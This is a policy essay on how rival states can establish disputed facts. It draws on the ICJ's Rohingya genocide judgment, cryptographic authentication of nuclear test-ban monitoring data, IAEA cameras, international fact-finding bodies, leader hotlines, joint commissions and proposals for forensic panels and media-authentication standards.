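On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. Becker and Trapp note that the court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (*The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026).

Myanmar refused to admit a UN fact-finding mission, so the mission interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses outside the country and studied satellite images. In its genocide case against Myanmar, The Gambia relied on the mission's reports, reports from a separate UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, and satellite imagery, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

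Myanmar's lawyers attacked the reliability of this material. Christopher Staker, who led them, argued that judges could not assume that a non-governmental organisation's report proved the fact for which The Gambia cited it, Courthouse News (2026) reported. Myanmar also complained that the UN mission's reports quoted anonymous witnesses, according to the legal website Just Security. The Gambia replied by citing an earlier case in which the ICJ had given "considerable authority" to a UN report on the fall of Srebrenica, partly because the report drew on comprehensive sources, as Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) explains.

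The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes 24 paragraphs to the weight of the two UN bodies' reports, twice as many as to witness statements, and four to Myanmar's failure to cooperate. Individual videos and photographs probably mattered mostly through reports by investigators who had already checked them. That makes it harder for an accused government to win by attacking a single clip, but it also makes the judges depend on the quality of the UN investigators' work.

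The judgment also examines another kind of digital evidence: hate speech from a network of Facebook accounts linked to the military. For such posts, whether the military controlled the accounts matters more than whether a camera recorded a real event.

Photographs and interviews had supported each other at Inn Din, a village the judgment covers. Reuters journalists obtained pictures of ten Rohingya men kneeling and later lying dead, and Buddhist villagers admitted to the reporters that they took part in the killings. Myanmar's army acknowledged in January 2018, when two of the journalists were already in jail, that its soldiers had been involved.

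The judges found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and that about 392 villages had been wholly or partly destroyed, according to an online guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had seriously violated human rights, but they disagreed with the majority about intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a court may infer this from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The dissenters thought that the army might have meant to drive the Rohingya out or to punish them collectively. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on the test but not on what the evidence allowed them to infer. Better authentication of videos would not have settled that disagreement unless a video showed a commander explaining his plans.

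### Years after the crisis

The judgment came seven years after The Gambia filed its case and nine years after the killings. By then Min Aung Hlaing, who had commanded Myanmar's army in 2017, had overthrown the elected government. Even *Corfu Channel*, which took about two and a half years from the explosions to the judgment on responsibility, was far too slow to help a government decide whether to retaliate.

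Many disputes never reach the ICJ because it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, for instance in a treaty. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention. Most air strikes on schools and markets are not plausibly genocide, so the victims' government would need another agreement with the attacker to sue.

The court can act much faster to protect evidence. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, the judges unanimously ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance, according to UN News (2026). The judges need only find the claims plausible to issue such an order. But other governments cannot learn from the order what happened, and it relies on the accused state to protect material that might incriminate it.

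Of those who test disputed recordings, only open-source investigators regularly finish while a crisis is still going on. Human Rights Watch published its findings on the Minab graves five days after the disputed photograph appeared. Such findings are not legally binding, and a hostile government can call the investigators biased. But investigators who save the files and record their methods give a court evidence it can examine later, when posts have disappeared and witnesses have died or forgotten details.

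A government that calls a recording fake this week has little reason to fear a judgment nine years away. The judgment may not end the denial either. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" the next day, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). Albania did not settle Britain's claim for compensation until the 1990s, after its communist government fell.

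## What treaty monitoring offers to disputes over recordings

Investigators and courts usually start work after a disputed recording has appeared, but arms control engineers were able to start earlier. In the early 1970s, staff at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, were designing seismic stations to be placed on Soviet territory to monitor Moscow's compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Each government expected the other to cheat. The Soviet Union might feed a station false readings to hide an explosion. If a station did record one, Moscow might accuse Washington of inventing the data.

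Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, and his colleagues took nearly two decades to work out how the Soviet Union, the United States and third states could all trust the same data.

### A sensor that both sides can trust

The seismometers' first protection was physical. Ross Anderson, a British security engineer, explains in *Nuclear Command and Control* that they sat in a steel tube inside a drill hole backfilled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig them out would probably shake them, and they would record the attempt.

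The Soviet Union, as the host, also had to be able to read the data. Encryption would have stopped it from inserting false readings, but the Soviet Union would not have accepted encrypted transmissions, because the station might have been sending more than the treaty allowed. Soviet officials already regarded military inspection without disarmament as espionage, according to a history by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

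Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes the compromise he and two colleagues found in 1972. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from them with a secret key. Soviet officials could read everything but could not produce a valid code for false readings. Once a block of data had arrived, the Americans would hand over the key for that block so the Soviets could recalculate the code and confirm that it hid no message. The next block would use a new key.

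This system could convince the United States but nobody else, because anyone who holds the key can create codes as well as check them. If the station recorded an explosion, the United States would know the data was genuine and could respond alone, as it had in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. But if it took the data to the United Nations, the Soviet Union could call the data an American forgery, and the United States could not prove otherwise.

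Public-key signatures, which other researchers first described openly a few years later, separate the ability to check a signature from the ability to create one. The Soviet Union and the United Nations could therefore check the station's signature without being able to forge it. In the simplest version, however, the United States would install the signing device and know its secret key, so it could still forge data. Outsiders needed assurance that no government could have made the signature alone.

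Simmons proposed putting at least three signing devices in the hole. The host, the monitoring state and a neutral arbiter would each build one and keep its key secret, and the data would pass through all of them. A forger would need every key, so each participant, as *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* puts it, "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed". If Moscow published its own key so that it could say anyone might have forged the data, the other two signatures would still count. If Moscow and the arbiter conspired, the Americans would still know whether the data was genuine, but they could no longer prove it to others.

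Anderson describes another approach, in which the package generates its keys only after both sides have sealed it. If an official made the key instead, a government could disown a signed message by claiming that the official had defected.

Each side might also suspect that the other's equipment contains hidden components. To address this, the builder can supply several copies and let the other side choose which to take apart. If the builder hides a transmitter in one of ten devices, and the other side dismantles nine at random and installs the tenth, the transmitter has a one-in-ten chance of escaping discovery.

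Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed that some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, so the signer can send a hidden message by choosing among them. This mattered for an American plan to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, in which Soviet sensors would report whether each silo was full without revealing which silo it was. But ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, and a computer could find a signature containing the right ten bits after about a thousand attempts. Anderson's remedy is a method that allows only one signature for each message.

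### Signed data in use

Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key signatures for a system shared by many countries. The treaty is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not. But its organisation in Vienna already operates most of the monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified, according to the CTBTO (2026).

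Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations protect their data. A security token generates the signing keys, and a switch signals if anyone opens the locked vault or cabinet. If a signature fails verification, the data centre in Vienna does not use that data to detect explosions. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

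Comparing a station's data with data from other stations may matter more than checking its signature. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a notice for a course in April 2026, invites member states to nominate operators, who learn to generate a station's keys. This seems weaker than Simmons's design, since a host's own nominee may help set up the signature. But a host that falsified its own station's data would still have to explain why instruments in other countries had detected an explosion.

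Authenticating recordings can do little to settle a dispute, as an accusation against China showed in February 2026. On 6 February an American official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify tests with yields equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far too small for it to determine their cause.

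China's ambassador in Vienna cited the first statement to refute the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement was weak support because DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its tests by exploding devices in large underground cavities. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American study which estimated that a cavity in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The network would probably have failed to identify a test of that size, so the lack of a detection has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

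The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The governments disagreed about what the signals meant, not about whether they were forged. Inspectors could have looked for radioactive traces, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it enters into force.

Nuclear inspectors use signed pictures too. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and its newer models protect their pictures with three layers of cryptography. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues explain in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that the camera signs each picture close to the light sensor, inside a case that shows if someone has tampered with it. These protections cannot reveal that someone has put a photograph of the room in front of the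 lens.

The proposed remedy is to shine a spot of light into the room and change its colour or position unpredictably. If the spot does not appear in the picture as expected, the camera is not showing the live scene. A test version projected a spot onto a toolbox. Two cameras can also film each other.

All this equipment works only while the host country consents to it. Georgia Tech reports that Iran removed the agency's cameras from its centrifuge halls in June 2025. A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). But the removal was obvious, so other governments could treat it as a reason for suspicion.

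### Why a witness's phone is different

Neither government has inspected the phone of someone who films an air strike. The accused state never agreed to trust the phone and can say that its owner, or a foreign intelligence service, tampered with it. There are also no years of earlier recordings from the same spot to compare with the footage.

A treaty sensor runs all the time, so it cannot record only what suits one side, and a gap in its data needs explaining. A witness, by contrast, may start filming after the first explosion and stop when she has to run. If a government shuts down the internet, as Iran did on the day of the Minab strike, no one can infer from the lack of videos what people would have filmed.

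Human rights groups could still borrow the idea of dividing trust among rivals. Someone who receives a video could immediately send its hash to archives in, say, Brazil, Malaysia and Norway, and each could sign and date it. To claim that the video was made a month later, the accused state would have to accuse all three archives of lying. The signatures would not rule out a fake prepared before the strike, but the forger would have had to predict details such as the weather and the damage.

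Fixed cameras in a conflict zone come closer to Simmons's sensor. From 2014 to 2022, with Russia's and Ukraine's agreement, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) watched the front line in eastern Ukraine, using drones and cameras installed at some of the worst flashpoints. In August 2018 a drone filmed lorries crossing from Russia at night where there was no border post. Because the footage came from the OSCE, Moscow could not dismiss it as Ukrainian, but it did not show what the lorries carried.

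### Institutions that have had to establish denied facts

Several international bodies have investigated events that a government denied. They differ most in how far they depended on that government.

| Body | Access | Originals | Acceptance by both sides | Speed | After a party rejected the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban organisation | Stations worldwide, but no inspections yet | Signed data, shared with member states | Broad for the data, not for what it means | Same day | States keep arguing |
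| Chemical weapons investigators in Syria | Needed Syria's consent and safe passage | Some samples of their own, others from third parties | Syria and Russia rejected key findings | Nearly five years to name the attacker at Douma | Member states suspended Syria's voting rights |
| MH17 investigation team | Limited at first by fighting | Wreckage, and phone calls that Ukraine intercepted | Ukraine was a member and Russia was not | Two years to name the weapon, eight to a verdict | Russia did not hand over suspects |
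| UN fact-finding missions | Often refused | Interviews and copies of recordings | The accused state often rejects them | Usually a year or more | Courts may use the findings later |
| OSCE monitors in Ukraine | Broad on paper, often blocked in separatist areas | Their own camera and drone footage | Both states agreed to the mission | Daily | Russia blocked the mission's renewal |
| ASEAN observers on the Thai-Cambodian border | Each team stayed on its host's side | Mostly their own site visits | Both states agreed to the observers | Days | Fighting resumed |

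Monitors who need both sides' consent often have to avoid assigning blame. In their daily reports, OSCE monitors counted explosions and often gave their direction, but usually did not say who had fired. Readers could sometimes work this out from a map.

The chemical weapons investigators had the same restriction at first. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, they took two weeks to reach the site, and their mandate was to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, not who had used it. Russia brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to say that a video of victims in a hospital was staged. It had already vetoed the renewal of a separate UN body that could assign blame. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let its investigators assign blame. In January 2023 the investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter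 had dropped the chlorine cylinders.

Collecting physical evidence directly makes a finding harder to dismiss. OPCW inspectors seal their samples and send them to more than one laboratory. The team investigating Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, had to rely partly on phone calls intercepted by Ukraine, which had an obvious interest in the result. Investigators compared the calls with data from phone masts. In September 2018 Russia's Defence Ministry said that videos of the missile launcher were fake, pointing to supposed errors in perspective. A Dutch court nonetheless convicted three men in their absence in 2022. The International Civil Aviation Organization's council and the European Court of Human Rights found against Russia in 2025, but Moscow still denies responsibility.

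The observers on the Thai-Cambodian border arrived quickly but had little power. After five days of fighting in July 2025, the two governments accepted teams of military attachés from other members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A team in Thailand could look at a crater or a landmine but could not cross the border to question Cambodian soldiers. In November a mine maimed a Thai soldier. Thailand said Cambodia had laid it recently, Cambodia denied this, and Thailand suspended the peace agreement. Heavy fighting resumed in December. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, then proposed sending observers with support from American satellites, which would have let them see both sides of the border.

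The OSCE mission came closest of these bodies to what a crisis requires, because it had its own recordings and published every day. But all 57 participating states had to agree to renew its mandate, and it closed within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, when independent observers would have been most useful.

### Private channels between leaders

A direct line between governments can settle some doubts about what leaders have said. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline. It carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Each government supplied the other with the key tapes needed to read its messages, so an impostor would have needed those tapes as well as access to the line.

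Governments can use such a line to ask whether a leaked speech is genuine, or whether a leader reported dead online is still in charge, but they cannot use it to confirm that the answer is honest. In a dispute over a massacre or troop movement, the line only gives the accused government another way to deny responsibility.

The flaw in Simmons's 1972 scheme becomes an advantage when governments exchange private messages. If two governments share a key, each knows that a message with a valid code came from the other, because it did not write the message itself. But if one of them publishes the message, outsiders cannot tell from the code which government wrote it. A leader can therefore make a private threat or concession that her rival believes but her own voters cannot verify. A digital signature would remove this protection, because it stops the signer from disowning the message. Mukhortova's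 comparison of the two methods for test-ban inspections lists this property, called non-repudiation, among the functions of signatures.

A voice call gives the speaker less protection. In June 2025 Cambodia's former leader, Hun Sen, released a recording of a private call in which the Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, criticised a Thai army commander. She acknowledged the call and apologised, and Thailand's Constitutional Court removed her from office in August. Text authenticated with a shared-key code would have been easier to disown, though the denial would still have been false.

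The main objection to hotlines is that a government can refuse to answer, which no technical design can prevent. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. But rivals sometimes do answer when both want to end a crisis. On 10 May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers used their existing hotline to agree to stop four days of fighting.

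### Joint incident commissions

A joint commission suits disputes at a border, where both sides have records and neither controls the whole site. In August 2010, Israeli and Lebanese soldiers fought a deadly clash over the cutting of a tree. The next day, UN peacekeepers announced that the tree had stood on Israel's side of the UN's withdrawal line. Lebanon could still dispute the line, but the location of the tree was no longer in doubt. The peacekeepers could act fast because they were already there and regularly hosted meetings of officers from both armies. In August 2025, the Security Council decided to end their mission on 31 December 2026.

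Creating a commission after an attack is much harder. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. India did not accept the offer and launched strikes on 7 May. India had reason to doubt the offer. In 2016 it let Pakistani investigators visit an air base at Pathankot after militants attacked it, and a Pakistani newspaper then quoted an unnamed member of the team as saying India had staged the attack.

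The objection about consent is therefore strong, but states can consent before they know who will be accused. The voting rules for later inspections then matter a great deal. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51 states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This second rule makes it much harder for an accused state's friends to block an inspection. Even so, no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps for fear of retaliation, or of embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

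Even permanent commissions fail if one side leaves. From 2014, Russian and Ukrainian officers worked in a joint centre meant to help enforce the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

Commissions also need records that the accused state holds, such as targeting files. Newer work on arms control suggests a way to stop states from rewriting them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way to track warheads without intrusive inspections or the disclosure of sensitive data. One of its tools is a commitment, a code that a state calculates from a record and a random number and then publishes. The code doesn't reveal the record, but if the state later discloses both the record and the number, anyone can check that the record hasn't changed.

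Two rival states could use the same tool for military operations by sealing their strike logs and drone footage every night. After a disputed attack, a commission would ask to open the envelope for that day. A state could refuse, or it could have sealed false logs, but it could not secretly change them after news of a bombed school had spread. This would help most with killings and border incidents. It would not have helped the protesters whom Iran's forces killed in January 2026, because no other state would have had a right to ask for the logs.

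### A standing forensic panel

Volunteer experts in WITNESS's rapid response force examine disputed recordings for journalists. Governments could create a permanent version of this force, with laboratories in several rival countries. Each laboratory would separately examine the original file, or the best available copy. An accused state would find it harder to dismiss a result that a laboratory in a friendly country had also reached.

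An expert panel would help most with disputes over leaders' words, because the question is often whether the person said them, and experts have many genuine recordings for comparison. It would help less with killings. The panel might confirm that a video showed a real explosion and still not know who had fired, so it would have to work with geolocation experts and people who could interview witnesses. In disputes over military moves, it could show that a soldier holding a flag was AI-generated, but not who controlled the town.

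Powerful states could prevent such a panel from being created. In the 1970s France proposed supplying international organisations with satellite pictures, but the idea failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*. The UN General Assembly, however, can create a body without risking a veto in the Security Council. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15 to create one to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. A panel created this way could not force anyone to hand over a file, but it would not need to if the file was already public.

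Another risk is that the panel comes to serve the governments that pay for it or choose its members. Small contributions from many countries would reduce this risk, as would a rule that experts cannot judge their own government's evidence. The panel should also publish disagreements among its members from the start. An OPCW inspector's assessment, leaked in 2019, contradicted the official conclusions about the cylinders at Douma. Russia used it to attack the whole investigation, and the attack was more effective because the organisation had not published the assessment itself.

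A panel could even strengthen some false denials. Experts will often find a compressed video inconclusive, and the accused government can claim that this clears it, as China did with the test-ban organisation's first statement. The panel could reduce this risk by reporting a likelihood ratio, since a ratio close to 1 would show that the tests had settled nothing. Some officials would still misquote it, but journalists and other governments could easily correct them.

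To respond quickly, the panel could publish a provisional answer within two days, listing the tests it had completed, and revise it when a better copy turned up. That might be soon enough to influence a vote on sanctions, but it would be too late for a government deciding within an hour whether missiles are on their way.

### Common technical standards

Rival governments could also agree on how to check a file without agreeing on what it shows. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, runs a project on standards for authentic media with two other international standards bodies. In July 2025 the project published a survey of existing standards and a paper advising governments on how to use them.

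The ITU has the advantage of a wide membership that includes Iran, Russia, China and the United States. Officials in Tehran might more readily accept a test their own engineers helped write than one from C2PA, an industry group led by American companies. China already has its own national standard for labelling AI-generated material. Without a common format, software in one country may treat a recording signed in another as unsigned.

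Standards would be most useful for official statements, which governments can sign when they publish them. They would do little to support evidence of troop movements that a state wants to hide. They could harm witnesses to killings if governments used the standards process to require names or locations in every signed file. Privacy experts and human rights groups would need real influence in the negotiations, which governments and large companies can more easily afford to attend. ITU standards are voluntary unless countries write them into law.

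A modest standard for handling original recordings might be easier to agree on than a universal signature. It could specify how a platform keeps the first copy of a video it removes, how a witness hands over a file without revealing her name, and how several archives record the file's hash. These procedures would work with the phones that people in war zones already own, without the need for signing cameras.
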